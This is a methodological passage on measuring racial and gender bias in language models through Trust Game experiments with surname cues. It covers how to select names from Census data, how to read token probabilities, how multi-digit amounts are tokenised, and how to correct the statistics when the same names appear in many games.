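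Most of Wei and colleagues' models sent well over $2 on average, so equality can't fully explain their transfers. It might fully explain those of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which averaged between $1 and $2. The unequal sums could also affect the comparison between names. Ms. Diallo is much poorer than Mr. Burns, and a model that associates some surnames with need might send those players more out of charity. Running the same names with $10 for each player would show whether the gap between names depends on the trustee being poorer.

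### Checking that the model understands the rules

Wei and colleagues wrote three comprehension checks, each an incomplete sentence that ends in a dollar sign and has one right answer. Suppose Mr. Burns passes $4. The model first fills in how much Ms. Diallo receives, which is 3 × 4 = $12. The researcher adds the correct answer to the prompt and asks for her new total, 2 + 12 = $14. The researcher then adds that answer too and asks how much Mr. Burns has left, 10 − 4 = $6. The researcher can repeat the sequence for every amount from $0 to $10.

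Chaining the questions makes the later ones easier than they would be if asked separately. The prompt already contains the $12, so the model doesn't have to work out the tripling again to reach $14.

None of the three questions covers the trustee's decision, so a model could answer them all correctly without considering that the trustee may return money. A fourth question would help: "If Ms. Diallo then returns $5, how much does Mr. Burns have?" The answer is $6 + $5 = $11.

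Passing also doesn't show that the model uses the rules when it predicts an amount. It may be able to multiply by three and still choose $5 because that is a common amount in stories about sharing $10. A researcher can test this by changing the rules and checking whether the prediction changes. A model that takes returns into account should usually send less when the trustee can't send anything back.

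Wei and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the checks, arguing that if a model answers all three correctly, any variation in the amounts is most likely due to the gender or race that the names suggest. Their own results count against this. Phi-2's predictions of what Mr. Burns would give to Black women had a range of 61 cents, which neither race nor gender can explain.

Surnames also differ in how common they are, how many tokens they take up, and what class or country they suggest. Some belong to famous people or characters. The White investors in the study included Mr. Burns, which is also the name of the miserly boss in *The Simpsons*, and Mr. Bean. Comprehension checks can rule out one explanation, that the model misunderstood the arithmetic, but the researcher has to run them with every pair of names because a model might make more mistakes when a surname is rare.

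Few researchers run such checks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments with language models and found that only one had used comprehension questions. They recommend these questions especially for complex tasks.

### How much the wording moves the results

Changes to the prompt that look trivial can shift how much some models give but hardly affect others. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran a dictator game with eight models. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the sum and the unit, one at a time, with eight options for each. The units included dollars, Bitcoin and kilograms of rice. So that the result would not depend on one wording, they wrote ten neutral versions of the game and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each setting.

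Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except in Mixtral. The long system prompts from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude's long system prompt did not, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Gemini was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout. Einwiller and colleagues plot these shifts but don't report average changes, so they are hard to compare with a gap of a few cents between names.

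The form of the answer can matter as much as the instructions. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five decisions from four games: a dictator game, both roles in an ultimatum game, a game about contributing to a shared fund, and a game of risk. They collected 100 valid answers for each decision. In one condition the model could name any amount, and in another it had to pick from a list of 21. The list significantly changed the average answer in 11 of the 20 comparisons.

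Wang and colleagues also added personas to the system prompt, for example by changing "a helpful assistant" to "a helpful female assistant". This changed the average in 35.7 per cent of 280 comparisons. Occupation personas, which came with a long list of tasks, changed it in 48.3 per cent of cases, compared with 26.3 per cent for personas based on gender, age, education and ethnicity.

These percentages measure how often a change was statistically detectable, not how large it was. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 in all 100 of its ordinary dictator games, so even a small shift would be detectable.

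A separate experiment measured how putting many questions in one prompt affects consistency. Each model made 25 decisions about dividing points between itself and another player, and the researchers scored the consistency of its choices, with 1 meaning fully consistent. When all 25 questions came in one prompt instead of one at a time, the score fell from 0.968 to 0.756 for Llama and from 0.994 to 0.889 for Qwen. GPT-4o and DeepSeek stayed above 0.99. Smaller models evidently become less consistent when given many decisions at once.

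Other researchers changed the wording and found little effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a shared-fund game as a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed generously. The reasoning model o1-mini gave somewhat more than before, but still much less than Llama. The story version ran only once, compared with five runs of the original.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that, in a pilot of an ultimatum game, GPT-4o behaved much the same after another model rewrote the system prompts. But the pilot covered only proposers instructed to be greedy, and an instruction that strong probably makes the rest of the wording matter little.

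These experiments all measured how much a model gives overall, whereas a name test measures the difference between names. A change in wording can affect one much more than the other. Suppose a model sends $5.00 to Ms. Baker and $4.80 to Ms. Diallo under one wording, and $7.00 and $6.80 under another. Both amounts rise by $2.00, but the gap stays at 20 cents. If a third wording produced $5.00 and $5.10, the average would barely differ from the first, but the gap would reverse. The evidence on wording is therefore a good reason to test several versions of a prompt, but it doesn't show that gaps between names are unstable.

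### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The safest comparison changes only the cue under study. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two dictator game prompts that differ only in whether they describe the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Similarly, a name test can change the trustee's surname and keep the title, or change the title and its pronoun and keep the surname. The investor's name, the starting sums, the multiplier, the order of the sentences and the form of the answer should stay the same.

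This rule is easy to break by accident. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared how models cooperate across prompt languages and payoff sizes. The effect of payoff size differed between languages by a factor of about two within every model. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts also stated the player's objective differently, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to language alone. A name test in two languages would have the same problem unless the translations matched closely.

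Researchers should also set and record the system prompt, which they can do through a programming interface. On a chatbot's public website, they usually can't see the system prompt, and the company may change it from one day to the next. Each game should also start a new conversation. If the conversation already includes a game in which the model sent $5 to Ms. Baker, the model may send Ms. Diallo $5 to be consistent. Wang and colleagues recommend asking questions one after another in a single conversation when one player has several decisions to make, but a name test needs only one decision per game.

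The researcher can then vary the rest of the prompt, running the complete set of names under each version. Useful versions include several neutral rewordings, equal and unequal starting sums, a game in which the trustee can't return anything, and both third-person and first-person framings. The researcher should calculate the gap within each version, because comparing Ms. Baker under one wording with Ms. Diallo under another would mix the effects of name and wording.

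Researchers have to choose the wording of the prompt before they see the results. Someone who tries 20 prompts and reports the one with the largest gap between demographic groups will find bias in almost any model. Aher and colleagues avoid this by judging a draft prompt only on its validity rate, the probability that the model gives one of the allowed answers. They revise the prompt until that rate is close to 1, and only then look at the simulated players' decisions.

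## Choosing titles and surnames

A title and a surname let a researcher suggest a player's gender and race without stating either. "Ms. Chen" is almost certainly a woman and probably has Chinese ancestry. The researcher can vary the title and surname independently, so two titles and surnames from five racial groups give ten combinations of gender and race.

First names make it harder to vary gender and race separately. Emily suggests a woman and, to most Americans, a White one, so replacing Emily with Jamal changes both at once. Most first names also signal age. The sociologist Johfre tested perceptions of 228 American names and found that people were much more likely to think of older-sounding names as White than as Black. Their guesses about age did not match actual birth years well, so a researcher can't control for perceived age by looking up when each name was popular.

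Full names can still work if the surname stays the same. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models treat job applicants, borrowers and patients, pairs names such as Greg Walsh and Emily Walsh. But the two first names may also suggest different ages or social classes.

### Two ways of ranking surnames

Aher et al. and Wei et al. both started from the US Census Bureau's 2010 list of 162,253 surnames. The list gives the number of people with each surname and the percentage in each racial group. The Bureau withholds some percentages to protect privacy, so Wei et al. split the remainder equally among the groups with missing figures. For example, if a surname's published figures were 89 and 5 per cent, with two missing, they filled in 3 per cent for each.

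Aher and colleagues kept only surnames for which at least 90 per cent of bearers belonged to one race, a threshold on Pr(race | name), and then took the 100 most common for each race. This works well for Hispanic surnames, because even the most common, such as Garcia and Rodriguez, pass the threshold. The Black list begins with Smalls, Jeanbaptiste, Diallo and Kamara, and consists mostly of African and Haitian names. Many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among White Americans, so the threshold excludes those names. It excludes even Washington, although most people with that surname are Black.

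Wei and colleagues ranked surnames by Pr(name | race), the probability that someone of a given race has a given name. Bayes' theorem connects the two probabilities:

Pr(name | race) = Pr(race | name) × Pr(name) ÷ Pr(race)

Pr(race) is the same for every name in one race's list, so it doesn't affect the order. Pr(name) is proportional to the number of people with the name. The ranking therefore depends only on how many people of that race have the name, which is the total number of people with the name multiplied by the share of them who belong to that race.

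| Surname | Bearers | Group | Share in group | Bearers in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 1,625,252 | Black | 47.68% | about 775,000 |
| Johnson | 1,932,812 | Black | 34.63% | about 669,000 |
| Smith | 2,442,977 | Black | 23.11% | about 565,000 |
| Smith | 2,442,977 | White | 70.90% | about 1,732,000 |
| Miller | 1,161,437 | White | 84.11% | about 977,000 |
| Smith | 2,442,977 | Native American | 0.89% | about 21,700 |
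| Begay | 17,553 | Native American | 93.84% | about 16,500 |

Williams, Johnson and Smith are the top three names on the Black list, though most people with any one of these names are not Black. Similarly, Lee ranks above Kim on the Asian list, though 42 per cent of Lees are Asian, compared with 94 per cent of Kims.

The formula alone also can't produce separate lists. Smith appears only on the Black list, but it has more White bearers than Miller, the top name on the White list, and more Native American bearers than Begay, the top name on the Native American list. Wei and colleagues must therefore have assigned each surname to a single race.

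They criticise the 90 per cent method for giving too little weight to how common a name is. Pr(name | race) measures how common a name is among Black Americans, for example, so it is useful for simulating a typical group of people. But a test of bias depends on the model linking the name to a race, and Pr(race | name) is the better guide to that.

A weak link between surname and race can hide most of a bias. Suppose a model sends $5 to a player described as White and $4 to one described as Black, and sends a named player the average of these amounts, weighted by the racial makeup of people with that name. Among Black and White people, 51 per cent of those named Williams are Black, compared with 11 per cent of those named Miller. Mr. Williams would get $4.49 and Mr. Miller $4.89, so a one-dollar bias would look like 40 cents. It would look like 13 cents if Mr. Smith replaced Mr. Williams.

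*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proves a similar result for researchers who guess people's race from their names and addresses. Assigning each person to their most likely group shrinks the measured difference between groups in proportion to the rate of wrong guesses.

### Asking each model to judge the names

For each race, Wei and colleagues combined the top 300 surnames from the Bayesian ranking with the 100 from Aher and colleagues and removed duplicates. They then had each base model judge every surname with both titles by completing true-or-false questions such as "Ms. Johnson is African American", with a separate question for each of the five races.

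They calculated the log-odds from the probabilities of "True" and "False" alone, as log Pr(True) − log Pr(False). This is zero when the two answers are equally likely and rises as "True" becomes more likely. They kept a name only if its log-odds were highest for the race that the earlier selection had given it.

Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.80 for "Ms. Booker is African American" and 0.30 for "Ms. Booker is White", with lower values for the other races. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85, so Ms. Booker stays on the list of Black names, with a gap of 2.23 between the top two races. For each race and title, the researchers kept the 17 names with the largest gaps.

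This second filter undid much of the Bayesian ranking. No model's final list of Black surnames includes Williams, Johnson or Smith. All 17 surnames on Phi-2's list for Black women, and 16 of the 17 on its list for Black men, are also on the list that Aher and colleagues made with the 90 per cent threshold.

The filter also gave each model different names. Phi-2's Black men include Mr. Mensah, Mr. Diallo and Mr. Traore, while Mistral-7B's include Mr. Parks, Mr. Freeman and Mr. Singleton. The two lists share no surnames. If one model treats Black men better than the other does, the difference could come from the names.

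Within a single model, the men's and women's surnames differ too, because the title can change the model's answer. Phi-2 identified "Mr. Bean" as White but not "Ms. Bean". Only 7 of the 17 surnames used for White men with Phi-2 were also used for White women. A gap between those two groups could therefore come from the surnames as well as the titles, so the main advantage of using surnames is lost. Keeping only surnames that pass with both titles would solve this by letting researchers compare Mr. Koch with Ms. Koch.

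The instruction-tuned models refused to infer race from names, so Wei and colleagues gave them the lists made by their base versions. This was a reasonable substitute, but it left open whether instruction tuning had changed the associations between names and race. Even when a model refuses to state these associations, they may still affect the amounts it predicts.

More recent models do answer such questions. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that models classified voters by race from their names more accurately than the standard statistical method, which combines surnames with local demographics. It also reports that the models remained accurate for voters who registered after the training data ended, so they were not just recalling voter records. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) suggests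 that this ability comes from books and news articles, which often mention people by name alongside their ethnicity, religion or nationality. Researchers can therefore often run the filter directly on an instruction-tuned model.

### The problem of circularity

It makes sense to choose names by the tested model's own associations, because if a model doesn't associate Ms. Smith with any race, we can't learn anything about racial bias from it giving her the same amount as Ms. Miller. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In most cases, the race a model inferred for the user predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had meant to signal.

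However, the filter selects the names that best fit the model's stereotypes. A name may be strongly linked to one race because the training text mentions it mostly in connection with race, poverty or immigration. Phi-2's treatment of Ms. Gueye and Ms. Cisse may then be a poor predictor of how it would treat Ms. Williams, whose surname is far more common among Black Americans. The measured gap in treatment could be larger than it would be for most people in the group.

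Morla and colleagues also note that asking models what names signal is circular, because the answers may reflect the associations that the test is supposed to measure. They therefore had both ten volunteers and four models rate their 30 names. The volunteers and the models all identified the intended race every time, but they differed on class. The volunteers rated the Black names as lower status in 56 per cent of ratings. One model did so in 93 per cent, and another, Qwen, never did. Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers are too few to represent the public, but they provide a check that doesn't depend on a model.

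Another weakness of the true-or-false question is that it mentions the race. A model may connect Mensah with "African American" when the question supplies both, but not when it is predicting an amount. Tonneau and colleagues put first names into their advice prompts and asked the models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 8.6 to 35.6 per cent of the prompts with Black names, depending on the list of names used. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, the figure was 99.3 per cent. Surnames might do better or worse than first names, but passing the filter doesn't guarantee that race affects the answer in the game.

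A safer procedure is to choose the names from Census data and human ratings, give every model the same names, and use the true-or-false question only to measure the strength of each association. If perceived race causes the gap, the gap should generally be larger for names with higher log-odds. That pattern would still be only a correlation, since the names with the highest log-odds may also sound the most foreign or belong to the most famous people.

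### What else surnames suggest

People infer social class as well as race from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 people. Respondents thought people with White and Asian names had the most education and the highest incomes, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. A model's response to class in a Trust Game could therefore look like a response to race. The model might send more to a trustee who seems poor, as charity, or send less because it predicts that a poor trustee will keep the money.

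These judgements can matter in practice. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, combined a survey about names with an experiment in which they wrote to US state legislators. Legislators' reply rates were related to whether a name suggested low status, even among names associated with the same race.

Most of this research uses first names or full names, so it can't show how much a surname contributes on its own. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names but only 21 surnames. A researcher who wants to match surnames by class will probably have to collect new ratings.

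Language models respond to a surname even on its own. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Algorithmic Inheritance*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 600 surnames from the United States and Thailand on scales from 0 to 10. It rated the surnames of America's richest people 1.9 points higher for wealth than common surnames, and those of prominent dynasties 2.2 points higher. It also rated both groups as less common, by 4.0 and 3.6 points. Fame, wealth and rarity are correlated in these names, so the ratings can't show which of them would affect decisions in the Trust Game.

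Famous surnames are a particular risk with the model-based filter, because a famous person can tie a surname firmly to one group. Llama2-13B's lists include Mr. Mayweather, Mr. Gandhi, Mr. Guevara and Mr. Hoover. The amount it predicts for Mr. Mayweather might reflect training text about a very rich boxer. Mr. Bean, who appears as a White investor for all three base models, shares his name with a British comedy character. The researcher can easily remove such names and check whether the gap between groups remains.

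Rarity is harder to remove, because comparing typical Hispanic and Native American surnames also means comparing common names with rare ones. Garcia has about 66 times as many bearers as Begay, the top name on the Native American list. Adding some rare Hispanic and White surnames would show whether a model treats unfamiliar names differently regardless of race. If a language model writes the lists, it could include common names that are poor signals of race. The model-written list of Asian surnames that Chasalow and colleagues used included Lee, although most Florida voters with that name are White or Black.

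Some surnames, such as the West African Diallo and Mensah, suggest recent immigration, while Booker and Jackson suggest a Black family that has lived in the United States for generations. Llama2-13B's list for Black men includes all four surnames, while Phi-2's is mostly West African. If Mr. Diallo receives less than Mr. Baker, the model may be responding to his apparent foreign origin.

Splitting the Black list in two would test this. Suppose Mr. Baker and Mr. Booker each receive $5.00, while Mr. Diallo receives $4.50. Foreign origin would then explain the gap better than race. If Mr. Booker also receives $4.50, race is the better explanation, although class could still contribute. Adding White surnames that suggest recent immigration, such as Kowalczyk, would make the comparison more complete.

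Hispanic names raise the same difficulty. Volunteers in Morla and colleagues' study judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95 per cent of ratings, and never judged people with Black or White names to be foreign-born. Morla and colleagues therefore don't interpret their results for Hispanic names as effects of race.

### Controls for these other cues

Crabtree and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely test how people perceive names before using them. They also tried signaling class by telling people that the named person had a high school, state university or Ivy League degree. People still placed those with Black names in a lower class than those with White names, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

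A researcher could add similar information to the Trust Game, such as that both players are nurses. The results for people suggest that this would reduce the influence of class without removing it. Varying the occupation separately from the surname would be more informative. If Ms. Jackson receives less than Ms. Olson when both are cleaners but the same when both are surgeons, assumptions about class probably explain part of the gap.

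Whether to control for class depends on the research question. Crabtree and colleagues note that associating Black people with poverty may be part of how racial discrimination works, in which case controlling for class would remove some of the discrimination under study. A researcher who wants to know how a model treats people with names like Ms. Jackson's can use names that signal both race and class. Attributing a gap to race alone requires names matched on perceived class, and even then a person's perceived race may influence the class that others assign to them.

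Using several surnames for each group prevents one odd name from deciding the result. The researcher can also drop each surname in turn and recalculate the gap. Morla and colleagues ran a similar check when they suspected that pronunciation mattered, removing everyone named Schroeder, a surname from the hardest name to pronounce. The direction of the effect stayed the same in three of the four cases where they had found an effect.

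Agreement between two lists of names is weaker evidence than it seems. Tonneau and colleagues used first names from three sources that hardly overlapped, and the lists changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the effects of Black and White names were about as strongly correlated, so most of the agreement probably came from including any name at all. This also makes comparisons with a nameless baseline harder to interpret, since the models may treat a player with a name differently from one without, whatever group the name suggests.

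A version that states the player's race provides another check. It avoids the effects of particular surnames' class associations and rarity, but makes the purpose of the test more obvious. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several kinds of cue and reporting the result for each separately, since an average could hide differences between them.

### Limits of the titles and racial categories

"Mr." and "Ms." make a fair pair because neither indicates whether the person is married. "Mrs." or "Miss" would add marital status for women only. "Dr." doesn't indicate gender but suggests education and a high income, so it would have to appear for both players.

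A test with only "Mr." and "Ms." can't show how a model treats non-binary people. In one experiment, Aher and colleagues added the gender-neutral title "Mx." and combined it with the same 500 surnames. But "Mx." is much less common in print than the other two titles, so a model might react to its rarity. Also, many non-binary people don't use it.

The racial categories are broad. The names for Asian women used with Phi-2 include Ms. Kwong, Ms. Kaur and Ms. Begum, whose surnames suggest Chinese, Sikh and Muslim families respectively. If the model favours one of these groups and penalises another, the average for Asian women could look neutral. Wei and colleagues also dropped the Census figures for people of two or more races and treated the remaining five groups as separate.

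Researchers don't have to keep these groupings when they analyse their results. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) notes that official rules for reporting who took part in US health research don't prevent scientists from using other categories in their analysis. In a name test, a researcher could report results for Chinese, Indian and Bangladeshi surnames separately.

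Other sources of names also have gaps. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* covers 338,000 surnames, about twice as many as the 2010 Census list, and uses the race that voters reported when they registered. But the voters all come from six Southern states, and the data have no separate category for Native Americans.

Comparable tables rarely exist outside the United States, and the groups that matter may be different. In Lebanon, for example, Chasalow and colleagues used names to estimate people's religious sect. A Trust Game set there would need surnames that suggest sects, and a new check that both people and the model recognise the sect each surname suggests.

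## Reading out the model's answer and comparing groups

Researchers need to turn the model's answers into amounts they can compare. They can run the same prompt many times and average the amounts the model writes, or run it once, read the probability of each allowed amount, and calculate the expected amount.

### Expected amounts and sampled answers

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for what Mr. Burns will send to each of two trustees.

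| Amount sent | To Ms. Baker | To Ms. Diallo |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

For Ms. Baker, the expected amount is

0.05 × $0 + 0.25 × $2 + 0.45 × $5 + 0.25 × $10 = $5.25

Ms. Diallo's column is the same except that 0.05 of the probability has moved from $10 to $2. That lowers the expected amount by 0.05 × $8, or 40 cents, to $4.85. The most likely answer is still $5 for both women, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would miss the gap.

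Sampling enough answers would show the same gap because, as Aher and colleagues explain, the probabilities equal the fractions of answers that infinitely many runs would produce. A limited number of runs is much less precise, because single answers range from $0 to $10, with a standard deviation of about $3. With 100 answers for each woman, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the chance error) is 43 cents, which is more than the gap itself. Reducing the standard error to 20 cents takes about 465 answers for each woman.

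Sampling also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, so it would write $5 for both women every time. Aher and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The expected amount can also hide differences in the answers users see. A model that always sends $5 and a model that sends $0 half the time and $10 the other half both have an expected amount of $5. In the example, no user would see an answer of $4.85, but 5 in 100 would see $2 where they would otherwise have seen $10. Publishing the probabilities alongside the expected amounts lets readers see these differences.

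### The validity rate

The model also gives some probability to tokens that make no sense as an amount, so the probabilities of the allowed amounts add up to less than one. The researcher divides each allowed amount's probability by this total, called the validity rate, so that they sum to one. If $5 has a probability of 0.36 and the validity rate is 0.80, the rescaled probability is 0.45.

Rescaling hides how often a model gives an allowed answer. Wei and colleagues reported validity rates, the combined probability of "True" and "False", for one of their true-or-false questions about race, whether "Mr. Johnson is African American". The rates were 96 per cent for Phi-2, 67 per cent for Llama2-13B and 43 per cent for Mistral-7B. Their results section gives no validity rates for the dollar amounts, which matter more for the game. Aher and colleagues reached a validity rate of 99.5 per cent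 with one model in their ultimatum game.

How much a low rate matters depends on where the rest of the probability went. Some of it may be on other spellings of an allowed answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of common variants, such as "red" and "Red", with and without a leading space. In the Trust Game, a researcher could likewise add the probability of "five" to that of "5". Probability on a refusal or unrelated text can't be recovered this way.

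The lower the validity rate, the further the rescaled average could be from the true one. Let V be the validity rate and m the expected amount after rescaling. If the leftover answers were all amounts between $0 and $10, the true average would lie between Vm and Vm + 10(1 − V). With m at $5, that range is $4.80 to $5.20 when V is 0.96, and $2.15 to $7.85 when V is 0.43.

The gap between two names can still be meaningful when the validity rate is low, if the leftover probability follows the same pattern for both. Researchers should therefore report the validity rate for each group. If a model refuses to name an amount more often for Ms. Diallo than for Ms. Baker, it is treating them differently, and rescaling would erase that difference.

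### When $10 is two tokens

A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, may split "10" into "1" and "0". A researcher who reads only the first token after the dollar sign will then mistake the start of $10 for $1. In the example above, the expected amount would fall from $5.25 to $3.00 for Ms. Baker and from $4.85 to $3.05 for Ms. Diallo. The 40-cent gap in Ms. Baker's favour would become a 5-cent gap in Ms. Diallo's favour. Leaving out $10 and rescaling the remaining probabilities would also be wrong, because it would shrink the 40-cent gap to 10 cents.

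The correct probability takes two steps:

P($10) = P("1") × P("0" after "1")

The researcher reads the probability of "1", adds "1" to the prompt, and reads the probability that "0" comes next. The probability of $1 is the probability of "1" minus the probabilities of $10 and any other continuation, such as $1.50.

This problem affects two of the three model families in the Wei study. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), Llama 2 and Mistral both split numbers into single digits. Wei and colleagues describe taking a distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to 10, but they don't explain how they obtained the probability of $10 for these models. The most suspicious result came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose averages were between $1 and $2, while the base model's were above $4. The model may have predicted small transfers, but if the researchers counted every "1" as $1, a model that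 often predicted $10 would give similar averages. Letting the model finish its answers would show which explanation is correct.

Newer models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the families that use a separate token for each digit, while newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The supplementary data in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show "10" as one token in Llama 3, two in Gemma and Qwen, and three in Mistral and Phi, where the first token is a space. In Mistral and Phi, the probability of the first token is therefore the probability of a space.

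The safest method is to tokenise the whole prompt with each possible answer attached and see which tokens the answer adds. Including the full stop or line break after the number also separates $5 from $5.50. Another solution is to give the investor $9, so that every amount has one digit, though this would make the results harder to compare with other studies.

### Models that hide probabilities or reason first

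Anyone can download Phi-2, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B and read every probability. Many of the strongest current models run only on their companies' servers, where access to probabilities is limited and changes between versions.

Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, points out that OpenAI's API returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of more than 200,000. The eleven amounts fit into this list unless alternative spellings take up too many of the places. A missing amount can't be more probable than the twentieth token, so the researcher can calculate the largest possible error.

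Reasoning models' answers are harder to read out. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request probabilities or set the temperature only when reasoning is switched off. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that these two models always reason before they answer. They also return an error if a developer writes the beginning of the reply, so the unfinished sentence that Wei and colleagues used won't work.

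Google added probabilities to its Gemini interface in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why newer models no longer returned them, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A study that relies on probabilities may therefore be impossible to repeat on the next version of the same model.

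Even with full access to a reasoning model's probabilities, the researcher has to sample many complete answers, because the probabilities after one piece of reasoning are a poor guide to how often the model would reach each amount. Once the model has written "so Mr. Burns will probably send half", $5 is almost certain to follow. In another run, its reasoning might lead to $3, which would then be just as certain.

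For these models, the prompt should ask for a whole number in a fixed place, such as the last line. The researcher then counts the refusals and unreadable answers for each name, which serves the same purpose as a validity rate. Running the names in random order also helps, because an update to the model could look like bias if all the games with Ms. Baker ran before it and all those with Ms. Diallo ran after it.

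Written answers are also a useful check on token probabilities when those are available. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that the first token's probabilities badly misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, especially on sensitive topics where they might refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable when the questions were altered. Mistral was the only model tested whose first token matched its written answer. Starting the model's reply with text that ends in a dollar sign should reduce the mismatch, because an amount has to come next, and it also makes it hard for the model to refuse.

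Instruction-tuned models may also put nearly all of their probability on one token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, while the base model's probabilities were more spread out. If a model gave $5 that same probability in the Trust Game for every name, its expected amount could only vary between $4.975 and $5.025. A tiny gap between groups might then show only that the model almost always answers $5.

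### How the Wei study arranged its games

Wei and colleagues used a factorial design, testing every combination of the trustees' gender and race, which gave ten conditions. To keep the design manageable, they used only two groups of investors, White men and Asian women, and treated each as a separate experiment.

Each group had 17 names, so pairing every investor with every trustee gave 289 games. When the investors and trustees came from the same group, 17 of these games would have had two players with the same name, such as Ms. Uddin and Ms. Uddin. The researchers dropped those games, and dropped 17 from every other condition to keep the numbers equal. That left 272 games in each condition and 2,720 in each experiment.

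The study used an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio of the two is called F, and it is around 1 when the groups differ only by chance. The analysis tests for a main effect of gender (a gap between men and women averaged over all races), a main effect of race, and an interaction, meaning that the gender gap differs from one race to another. It estimates ten averages from 2,720 results, which leaves 2,710 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the variation within groups. A comparison of two conditions, with 272 results each, has 272 + 272 − 2 = 542 degrees of freedom.

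### Why more games cannot replace more names

The 2,710 is far too high because the games are not independent. Each trustee appears in 16 games in a condition, and each investor appears in 16 games in every condition. If something about the name Ms. Diallo leads Phi-2 to give larger amounts, all 16 of her amounts will be high. Those amounts are closer to repeated measurements of one name than to 16 independent measurements.

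When a researcher reads the model's probabilities, the same prompt gives the same expected amount every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Running every game ten times would produce 27,200 results, but the repeats would be copies of the first run.

Suppose the average amount a trustee receives varies by surname within a group, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. That is close to the spread in the amounts Phi-2 predicted for Mr. Burns and several Black women. Suppose also that particular pairings of investor and trustee add another 10 cents of variation and that the investor's name alone makes no difference. The table shows how well different designs could measure a 10-cent gap between two groups of trustees under these assumptions. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

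| Design and analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 trustees per group, 16 games each, all games treated as independent | 1.9 cents | 5.2 |
| The same games, allowing for repeated names | 6.9 cents | 1.4 |
| 17 trustees per group, 1,000 games each | 6.9 cents | 1.5 |
| 34 trustees per group, 16 games each | 4.9 cents | 2.0 |

The gap looks almost certain to be real in the first row, but the second row shows that it could easily be due to which surnames happened to be on the list. Increasing the games per trustee from 16 to 1,000 hardly helps, but doubling the number of surnames does. Here, the 272 games in a condition carry about as much information as 21 independent ones.

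The formula behind the table is

variance of the gap = 2 × (N² ÷ J + P² ÷ JK)

where N is the standard deviation between names, P is the standard deviation between pairings, J is the number of trustees in each group and K is the number of games each trustee plays. More games make only the second term smaller. The first term shrinks only when J grows.

Some of Wei and colleagues' results remain statistically significant after the correction. Their largest gender gap was among Hispanic trustees when the investors were Asian women, where Phi-2 gave women more than men (t = 19.03). In the worst case, the 272 games in each condition provide only as much information as 17 independent games. Then t falls to about 4.8 with 32 degrees of freedom, and a gap that large would still occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments.

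The interactions are less secure. With White male investors, Phi-2's gender gap appeared to vary by race, with an F of 9.32. In the worst case, the correction divides F by 16, which gives 0.58, well within the range of chance. Even dividing by four would make the interaction non-significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The main effect of race in the same experiment had an F of 64.48 and would still be significant at the 1 per cent level after dividing by 16.

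### Treating names as random effects

A mixed-effects model allows for repeated names directly. It treats each amount as a sum:

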